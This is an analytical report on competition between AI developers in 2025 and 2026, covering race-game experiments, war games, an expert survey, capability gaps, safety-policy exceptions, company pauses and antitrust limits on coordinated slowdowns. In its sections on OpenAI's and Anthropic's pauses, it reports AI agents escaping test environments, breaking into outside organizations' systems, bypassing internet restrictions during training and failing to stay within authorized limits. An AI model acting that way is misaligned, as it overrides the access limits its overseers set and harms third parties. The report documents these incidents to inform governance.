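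People also varied much more among themselves than the models did. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play and found all eleven among the human players. 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three mostly safe patterns, and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. The models also differed in how they responded to danger. As the cap rose from 10 to 90 percent, unsafe play by Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100 to 54 percent, while GPT-5-nano's stayed between 12 and 15 percent.

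Instructions changed the models' behavior far more than the rules of the game did. The researchers told a model what attitude to risk its company's executive had, using one of six descriptions. Unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the boldest description than with the most cautious. A model that plays safely by default may just be following a different, unstated instruction, so these results are a poor guide to how a company's leaders would behave under pressure.

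The study also ran the game with three, four and five companies, which matters because the formal models mostly predict more danger with more competitors. Only the two small OpenAI models played these larger versions.

| Companies in the race | Each company's income per round if all are safe | Unsafe choices by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices by GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 16% | 84% |
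| 4 | 0 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | −0.2 | 22% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily more dangerous as competitors joined. This is weak evidence against the formal models, because there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk cap and number of companies. The payoffs also changed with the number of companies. When every company developed safely, each earned 1 unit a round in the two-company game, earned nothing with four companies and lost money with five. Even a clear increase in unsafe choices could have come from those lower earnings instead of the extra rivals. The study also had no matching two-company races, so it can't show what happens when a third company enters.

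It is also unclear how well the models understood what they were doing. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly but only 22 percent of those about how a move would change the state of the race. The researchers didn't run this test on the seven models they compared with people.

### War games with governments and companies

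Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise that, unlike either version of the laboratory game, includes governments. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and technology companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

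Each turn, a team takes up to two policy actions of its own invention and divides its research effort between projects. It can keep either kind of decision secret. A facilitator decides what happens next. The teams move toward AI that would transform society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did, and when a team builds it, a dice roll usually determines whether it is safe.

When research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing. They recruited each other's researchers and favored projects that would speed up further research. They spent much of their time telling governments that safety was important, but often gave it low priority internally. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn. Each then had to roll for safety, and a single failure spoiled the outcome for everyone. If two systems each had an independent 80 percent chance of being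 safe, for example, the chance that both were safe would be 64 percent.

Competition between American companies could also provoke China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that an opposing government sometimes launched a military attack when it thought the leading companies were neglecting safety. China was more likely to attack when the race had narrowed to two American companies that were cutting safety to beat each other. The leading country could therefore lose the benefit of its lead before any foreign developer caught up. Katzke and Futerman warned that a state project could provoke a preventive attack, but in these games a private race could do so too.

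Companies usually cooperated only after a government nationalized them or formed a public-private partnership with them. Players found full nationalization easier in China and partnerships easier in the United States. In most games, governments raced through their companies by funding them, buying their services or forming partnerships with them. States competed directly in a large minority of games, and doing so often required nationalization or a partnership.

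State involvement did not guarantee caution. Even after players had agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they found it hard to trust each other, and deception was common. A company might sign a treaty against advancing the frontier and carry on in secret. When both governments mostly stayed out, American companies had a better chance of building the most advanced AI first, but they often failed to deal with safety. The best results came when players recognized the danger early, built trust over years and signed international agreements with strict verification, though even then success usually depended on a dice roll.

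These games are useful for finding ways a plan could go wrong, but much less useful for estimating how often it would. The facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and they filled in a report form after only 17 of the 43 games. They also had to decide for themselves how an attempted nationalization turned out, or how safe an advanced system was. Some findings follow partly from the rules. For example, governments usually struggled to keep up, but the designers had made companies pull ahead unless governments acted early.

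The players were better informed than most people, and at least 39 games included someone working or training in AI development or governance. Most players belonged to circles already interested in AI risk. They could also take risks with the world that real officials could not, because the games lasted only a few hours and had no real consequences.

### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed every round.

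The experts rated 24 risks for the next five years, judging severity only for subjects they knew. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

The experts gave competitive dynamics, meaning a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, an average severity of 3.49 out of 5. This tied for the highest rating with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They put the chance of a catastrophe from competition by 2030 at 16.6 percent if companies and governments carried on as usual, and at about 7 percent with practical, cost-effective precautions. This was one of the largest drops for any risk.

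This might mean that the experts consider competition easier to control than dangerous capabilities, which remained at 12 percent. But Saeri and colleagues caution that a risk that starts high also has more room to fall. They deliberately left the precautions vague, so one expert may have imagined safety standards and another a limit on the pace of development. The drop is therefore not evidence for any particular remedy, including a merger. The experts also gave an 18 percent chance of catastrophe from power centralization, in which AI concentrates power and resources in a few hands, and this fell only to 11 percent with precautions. Consolidation would probably reduce the danger from competition but increase the danger from power centralization.

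The percentages themselves deserve little weight. Experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Saeri and colleagues note that participants in forecasting tournaments put the chance at only 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, although one tournament counted only disasters that killed at least 800 million people.

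The survey's main limitation for the safe-racing argument is that its definition of competitive dynamics covers both AI developers and "state-like actors". An expert worried only about China could have given the same rating as one worried only about rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic.

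## What competing American companies did in 2025 and 2026

The companies' conduct can help fill this gap, because some of it responds to domestic competitors rather than to China. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work for safety reasons while their competitors carried on, much as A did in the two-gap example. The example's predictions for OpenAI and Anthropic depend on how far ahead they were.

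### How long a company stays in front

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many tests of AI models into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, the lead changed 17 times and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*. After GPT-4, OpenAI's o1 held the lead longest, for just over three months.

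Epoch counts changes in the leading model, so its 17 changes include times when a company replaced its own model. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between companies, which would mean a company typically leads for two to three months. This is a rough figure because Globaia's index values don't quite match Epoch's.

The time a company leads before a competitor overtakes it is also the time the competitor needed to catch up, so the gap between American companies' released models is probably between a few weeks and three months. The gap between their internal systems could be quite different. Two companies that are exactly level will keep overtaking each other if they release models in alternate months, and a company that holds a model back for testing is further ahead than it appears from its products.

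### How far behind Chinese developers are

Epoch AI uses the same index to measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. For each day, it calculates how long it has been since the best American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the lag ranged from 4 to 14 months, and every model at the frontier was American.

Most newer estimates compare open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. This is a fair substitute for comparing Chinese and American models, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Epoch AI made this comparison for general ability in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both Chinese models, on hacking tasks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight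 Models on Cyber?*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, tested DeepSeek's model in five fields (CAISI, 2026) and later published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The most recent estimate, from October 2026, is in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and concerns GLM-5.2's successor.

| Measured by | Models compared with the American or closed frontier | Lag |
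|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, all fields | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

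These figures show no clear trend. AISI thought the gap in hacking had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for models released in 2025, but Epoch's October estimate is within that earlier range. The two organizations use different tests, which may explain the difference.

How far behind DeepSeek's V4 Pro appears to be depends on the tests. It was about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's, partly because some of those had never been published. The model nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 on an unpublished programming test. Developers can prepare a model for tests they know, so the unpublished ones are probably a better guide. However, CAISI is not neutral. The Decoder suspects it has a political agenda and points out that independent measurements show a steady gap, while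 CAISI reports a widening one.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index went much further and called the gap "effectively closed". According to Business Today (2026), the index's evidence included a lead of only 2.7 percent for the best American model in March. But a percentage is hard to convert into months, and models that are close on one scale can be far apart on another. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

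All these lags also measure how long ago American companies had the capabilities Chinese companies have now. A country that wants to use its lead needs to know how long its rival will take to reach its current capabilities. Epoch's four-month lag for open-weight models corresponds to 8 points on its index. The frontier has gained about 15 points a year since 2024, so at that pace a follower would need more than six months to reach the current frontier. It could need longer if the latest advances are hard to copy. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two American models made in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined a new Chinese model in July and found it still well below the newest frontier models.

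With these reservations, a national lead of four to eight months and a domestic gap of a few weeks to three months seem plausible. These ranges are close to the 6 months and 1.5 months in the two-gap example. An American company acting alone might stop for several weeks without losing first place, while the companies together could stop for several months without losing it to China.

### Safety policies with exceptions for competitors

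Frontier companies publish policies that list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards each capability requires. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both make allowances for what competitors do.

OpenAI added its exception in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company wrote that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It would first "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed" and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also check that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's.

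The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds, because once one dangerous system is on the market, a second may add little to the total. A company could therefore meet the condition because its competitor had behaved badly, and a third company could then cite the first two to justify its own release. The promise to stay more protective than the competitor doesn't prevent this, because that standard drops whenever the competitor weakens its safeguards.

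In the clause's favor, it applies only after a competitor releases a model, so a rumor about an unreleased one is not enough to invoke it. The public acknowledgment would also give critics and regulators a chance to object. Matching a competitor is not always harmful, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep each other slow by threatening to match any firm that speeds up. But OpenAI's clause only lets the company become less strict in response to a careless competitor and doesn't commit it to becoming stricter when a competitor does.

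OpenAI already seemed to be in a hurry when it adopted the clause. The Decoder noted that the update followed reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. In May 2026 OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to severe risks (OpenAI, 2026), but by August it was writing a new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for this work in July. OpenAI disputes that and says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

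Anthropic's exception is broader. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

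OpenAI's exception depends on how careful the competitor is, so a competitor that takes every precaution would not release OpenAI from its requirements. The same competitor could release Anthropic from a pause by being nearly as advanced. If a model usually stays on top for about seven weeks, Anthropic will rarely have what most people would call a significant lead. Anthropic's exception makes it behave much like the leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, which is only as safe as its lead over the next team allows.

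There is a reasonable case for the change. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone achieves far less than a common rule would. A promise that a company expects to break under pressure is also worth little, and competitors who don't believe it have no reason to respond. But if every leading company adopted the same condition, none would have to pause while the race was close, which is when the danger is greatest in the models.

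### Citing China against regulation

Companies have also used the race with China to argue against rules at home. In March 2025, in its proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI asked the federal government to protect American companies from burdensome state laws, arguing that China would benefit if they had to comply. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI again objected to a "50-state patchwork" of rules and said that AI at today's capability level should face few additional burdens.

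By September 2026 the argument that a slowdown would help China came more prominently from the government. Trump and his AI adviser, David Sacks, both held this view, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). OpenAI, meanwhile, reportedly supported two bipartisan proposals for safety tests of new models.

Anthropic instead cites the rivalry with China to support export controls, which are a form of regulation, and Amodei wants to slow down as much as the American lead allows. People who agree on the size of that lead still disagree about what to do with it.

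The China argument is stronger against a long halt, which could certainly end the United States' lead, than against a short delay. Suppose a safety test delays every American company by one month. A national lead of six months would fall to five at worst, and no company would lose its place to a domestic competitor. The delay would be much harder on a company that adopted the test alone, because a month could be most of its lead over other American companies. A company that opposes a short delay for everyone on the ground that China would win is therefore citing a smaller threat to itself than its domestic competitors.

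It is also unclear how hard China's government is racing toward the same goal. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI and mostly want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and other sectors. If he is right, the Chinese government might mind an American lead in superintelligence less than Aschenbrenner assumes. But Chinese companies may have other ambitions, and Chan adds that the military has long wanted to use AI for attack and defense.

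Some smaller companies suspect the leading ones of using safety in the same self-interested way. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, says calls for stricter safety could help the largest developers keep their lead by letting them write the rules for everyone else. A company could oppose regulation when it is behind and support it when it is ahead out of self-interest, so neither position is strong evidence of how dangerous it thinks AI is.

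### OpenAI's first pause

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This led OpenAI to pause parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

In August, after testing an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", as it explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. "Critical" is the highest level of danger in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

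On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was slowing down its AI training and moving resources to safety (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), for two weeks the company paused some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves through trial and error. It also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28.

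The pause was limited, and OpenAI's researchers kept experimenting. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August they ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, though some of that work may have been on safety.

Its competitors continued to release models. According to 9to5Mac, Elon Musk's AI company launched Grok 4.6 on August 12, and Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3. When Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, updated its Intelligence Index on September 7, Astra and Fable 5.1 shared first place with a score of 53.

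OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost customers either. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of Astra forced the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A shortage of computing power may even have reduced what OpenAI lost by pausing, if chips that would have trained new models could serve customers instead.

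The permanent safeguards could slow OpenAI more than the pause did. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent of its computing power. If that applied to all of the company's research, and if progress were proportional to computing power, OpenAI would lose roughly two months of progress a year. The true figure is probably lower, since neither assumption is likely to hold fully. Even so, a company with a lead of a few weeks would find it easier to stop for two weeks than to accept a continuing slowdown for years while its competitors don't.

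### Anthropic's paused training environments

Anthropic had similar problems. In late July it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations during badly configured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency (2026). At the end of August it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external tests of hacking ability. It had also paused for several weeks its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practice tasks.

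Claude Fable 5.1 came out the day after this announcement, so the pause did not prevent a major release. Three weeks later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, which took first place on the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 58. It is impossible to tell whether these models would have arrived sooner or performed better without the pause, but Anthropic was in a stronger position in late September than it had been in August.

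Under the February policy, Anthropic had little obligation to pause because its competitors were close behind or level with it. It paused anyway, which suggests that written policies can understate how cautious a company will be, at least once something has gone wrong.

OpenAI held back its largest run in August, the same month that Anthropic limited some of its training. The two companies apparently had no agreement, but each lost less ground than it would have if the other had continued at full speed. Their experience is therefore a poor guide to what happens when one company slows down and the others don't.

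### The September pause and the shelved model

OpenAI's second pause came after one of its agents got around restrictions on its internet access during a training run on September 20. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The company said it would resume training when it was confident in additional safeguards, but didn't set a date.

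A few days later Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that OpenAI had also abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits. This was the most costly decision of the summer, because OpenAI had expected to sell the finished model within weeks.

OpenAI's competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 on September 22, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, at first for a restricted group of users. OpenAI, which had shared first place on Artificial Analysis' index, fell 5 points behind Anthropic.

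The pause can't have caused that, however, because Anthropic must have trained Opus 5.5 before OpenAI stopped. The pause and the shelved release did remove OpenAI's likely response. GPT-6.1 Astra might have regained the lead in October, but nobody outside the company has the information to judge. If the pause also delayed later models, its full effect may not be visible until 2027.

OpenAI continued to launch other products. Its newsroom, *Safety*, lists a cybersecurity model called GPT-6 Cyber on November 5 and a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads on November 9. These launches don't show when training resumed, because a company can release a model it trained earlier.

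At the end of November, OpenAI described the September pause in the past tense and wrote that it had come "at a real competitive cost". The claim is plausible, but OpenAI gave no figures. The claim also supports the argument of the essay it appeared in, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for common safety standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

In the same essay, the company complained that it increasingly has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other developers meet comparable standards. It had just published data that could help others judge its own progress. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI released its models' log-perplexity scores, which measure how well a model predicts text (lower is better). On a fixed sample of the company's code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99,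 GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that these figures give competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress. No other developer's figures are available, and the scores may be hard to compare anyway, since companies train on different data and divide text into different units. Still, Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that firms can pace more easily when they can see each other's progress, and OpenAI accepted a small disadvantage to provide some of that information. Foreign developers can see the scores too, but scores reveal much less than the research findings whose publication worries Gan.

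### Did competition prevent caution or shorten it?

Competition did not make unilateral restraint impossible. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped valuable work when competitors were at most a few months behind, and OpenAI held back a model that it could have sold.

But in each case something had already gone wrong. Models that break into other organizations expose their makers to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so a company in any competitive industry would have reason to stop and fix such a problem to protect itself. The formal models deal with a danger that would mostly harm others. The pauses of 2026 are therefore little evidence of how companies would act if their systems seemed to work well and the danger was still only a forecast. The shelved model comes closest to that case, because OpenAI acted on internal tests before releasing it, although it did so after months of bad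 publicity.

It is harder to show that competition shortened the pauses. OpenAI's August pause lasted about two weeks and Anthropic's lasted several weeks, which is about as long as a company could stop without losing its place. That fits the theory that the domestic gap limits how long a company will wait, but the companies may simply have restarted because they had fixed the problem. Pauses that a company considered and rejected would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely hear of them.

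The companies' own statements support the theory more directly. On September 6, three days after OpenAI began to release Astra, its chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared standards. Siddiqui reports that Altman discussed a joint pause with staff that same week, but that rivals might be hard to persuade. Both men say they want to go more slowly, yet they run one of the companies setting the pace. They may exaggerate their reluctance because it makes them look responsible, but publicly doubting the safety of their own industry is unlikely to attract customers.

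Competition can also pull a company away from frontier research. When ChatGPT came under pressure from rivals, Altman declared a "code red" and told employees to improve it at the expense of other projects. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* describes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI might have to pause its pursuit of AGI to survive. Competing for customers and racing to superintelligence require some of the same staff and computing power, so a company can fall behind in one because it is working on the other. Shifting resources to current products may slow the most dangerous research for a time, but it doesn't increase the effort spent on safety.

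Competition probably did more to limit the length and scope of these pauses than to prevent them. The safe-racing argument depends on their length. A two-week pause uses at most about an eighth of a four-month national lead, but Aschenbrenner thought a developer might need to stop for six months. The September pause may have lasted longer than the others, but OpenAI made it alone and says it does not want to have to do so again without knowing what its competitors are doing.

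## Slowing rival companies together without merging them

The companies could avoid this problem by slowing down together. As the two-gap example showed, this gives them more time only if every developer near the frontier takes part. The companies also need a way to tell whether the others are cheating, and somebody has to decide when they may all speed up again.

### What the companies have promised

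On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) reports that the letter said the world lacks the tools "to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The signers did not promise to use those tools. Two days later, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described an industry consensus that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no company can risk starting one alone.

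Amodei's essay of September 12 was more specific. The law firm Holland & Knight sets out its three steps in *AI Pacing Agreements*:

1. Independent evaluators work inside each company with the kind of access an employee has, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common limits. For example, a model that can break into computer systems at a certain success rate might have to pass alignment tests before its developer goes any further. The companies might also limit the computing power used in training, or the use of AI to improve AI.
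3. Other governments, including undemocratic ones, join an agreement with inspections.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, since it requires no deal with competitors. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, and that Altman promised OpenAI would admit evaluators too. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes what the other executives endorsed as "variations" on the proposal. Nobody committed to a shared limit. Trump rejected the slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins".

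### What they had done by December

Companies are now letting the evaluators in, but with less access than Amodei described. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators don't get to see everything an employee would, partly to protect trade secrets. Their independence is also in dispute. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it.

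Anthropic also slowed down further on its own. In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining its next system. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the delay will last at least six weeks, until January, and longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its security by then. Dozens of engineers have moved from expanding capabilities to security and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller experiments continue and will make up some of the lost time.

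Unlike the summer pauses, this one did not follow a particular incident, so it is better evidence that a company will sometimes slow down because of a danger it only expects. The six-week delay is as long as A's lead over B in the two-gap example. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

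The same article reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models by the end of November, but it had launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier that month, as the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes. Those models must have been well advanced before Anthropic postponed the next one, so neither company's releases are a good guide to the pace of research.

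By early December, the companies had apparently not agreed on a common limit. Amodei wanted to restrict how quickly AI systems can build their successors. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. A company could follow one rule while breaking the other.

### Why an agreement to wait may be illegal

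Companies that settle such differences between themselves risk breaking antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade", which courts read as banning only unreasonable restraints. Some kinds of agreement are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without asking what harm they did. Courts judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the damage.

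Suppose companies A and B agree to stop development for 4 months. Customers then have to wait for better models, and neither company has to worry about losing business to the other in the meantime. A court may see this as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, which is normally illegal per se. It would be similar to manufacturers jointly closing their factories to keep prices up.

Holland & Knight think a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement whose only purpose is to restrict production. In a 1978 case, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to weigh that argument, because Congress had already decided that competition serves the public. Even under the rule of reason, then, A and B would have to show that their pause helped competition, for example by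 producing a better product, and preventing a catastrophe would not obviously count.

The legal risk of a joint pause depends on how the companies arrange it. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, all developers should stop work on similar models until they have suitable precautions. It describes four versions of this scheme, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) assesses the legal risk of each.

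| Version | Why the other developers stop | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They have a contract with each other | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each has a contract with the same auditor, who notifies them all | Substantial, with a better argument for the rule of reason |
| Pausing requirement | The law tells them to | None |

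Under the first version, A can announce that it is stopping, and B can then decide to stop too, as long as they don't make a deal. This is roughly how the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep each other slow. But A and B couldn't negotiate what counts as safe or when to restart, the issues on which cautious companies are most likely to disagree.

Felstead does not think the pausing agreement is certain to fail. Courts have sometimes applied the rule of reason to unfamiliar arrangements, or to industries such as sports leagues, where competitors must cooperate for the product to exist. But the companies would be taking a large risk. Federal agencies, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue, and a private plaintiff who wins can normally collect three times their damages. An assurance from friendly officials in Washington would not fully protect the companies.

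### Sharing safety research is easier

Companies face much less antitrust risk when they share safety work but set their own schedules. Felstead expects that joint tests, accident reports and exchanges of alignment methods would mostly be lawful under the rule of reason. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Holland & Knight suggest that a court would view an agreement to invest jointly in safety research, with each company choosing its own timeline, very differently from an agreement to slow down together.

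This kind of cooperation can shorten a pause by making safety work faster, but it cannot make B wait while A finishes. It is also riskier when it involves unreleased models, which can reveal what a competitor will sell and when. Companies that know each other's plans can more easily stop competing. However, Fudenberg and Koh's result on hidden capabilities suggests that mutual restraint depends on information about internal systems. An outside evaluator could partly resolve this conflict by confirming that a company is keeping to a limit without passing its plans to competitors. The lack of access that thezvi describes is therefore a serious weakness.

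### OpenAI's promise to help a competitor

OpenAI's charter makes a more radical commitment to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. In the two-gap example, B would then help A instead of chasing it, and A could use the time it would otherwise need to stay ahead.

Felstead identifies several gaps in the promise. The charter does not define a value-aligned project or say how close to success one must be. It says only that a typical trigger "might be" a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, so it would in effect judge whether its own promise applied. It could lawfully drop out of the race on its own, but helping a competitor would require that competitor's consent, and their agreement could be an illegal restriction of output.

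The promise is also least useful when the race is close. If two companies are a few weeks apart, each can believe it will be first, and both may pass the two-year mark at almost the same time. The promise binds only OpenAI, so a third company could continue while the first two worked out how to cooperate.

### What the government could permit

Federal agencies could reduce the legal risk by explaining what they allow. Their guidelines on cooperation between competitors lasted from 2000 until December 2024, when the agencies withdrew them and told companies to consult the statutes and past cases. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026) makes recommendations for a new version. Restoring the old text would do little for frontier developers. It treated cooperation as legally safe if the partners had no more than 20 percent of the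 market, or if at least three other independent research efforts could replace theirs. A pause covering the whole frontier would fail both tests almost by definition.

Felstead proposes a new antitrust exemption for joint safety research. Guidance would not stop private lawsuits, and a later administration could change it. Companies can also ask the Department of Justice how it would respond to a particular plan.

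New legislation would be more secure. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 guarantees that courts will judge many joint research projects under the rule of reason, and it lets companies limit any damages to the actual loss. Felstead reads it as excluding restrictions on output from these protections, so he suggests an exception for safety pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review. A draft bill from the Law Reform Institute copies a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. The bill would protect companies that exchange information or help each other with frontier risks, but as worded it might not protect an agreement to stop.

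Section 708 of the Defense Production Act could let rival companies slow down together under existing law. If the president finds that conditions may threaten the national defense, the government can invite competitors to draw up a voluntary agreement. The attorney general must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defense against antitrust suits, including private ones. In 2020, the government used this power to let medical suppliers coordinate to get more supplies to hospitals during the pandemic. An agreement to produce something more slowly would be a new use of the law and might end up in court.

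Section 708 would also require a president who wanted a slowdown. An antitrust waiver removes an obstacle for willing companies, but others could still refuse to join. Some critics oppose even a waiver. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks.

### Rules that bind every company

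Regulation avoids the antitrust problem because companies that pause to obey the law are not making an agreement with each other. It also reaches companies that would never volunteer, which is why Amodei, in a September essay, called it the most effective method of pacing.

The federal government has already delayed individual models. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. Each delay affected only one company's models and did not prevent other companies from catching up.

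State laws focus on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act is broadly similar and takes effect in January 2027. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) claims that these two laws and Illinois' SB 315 share requirements. OpenAI wants federal rules to build on the three laws and to include tests for severe risks, protection of unreleased model weights and a yearly independent audit.

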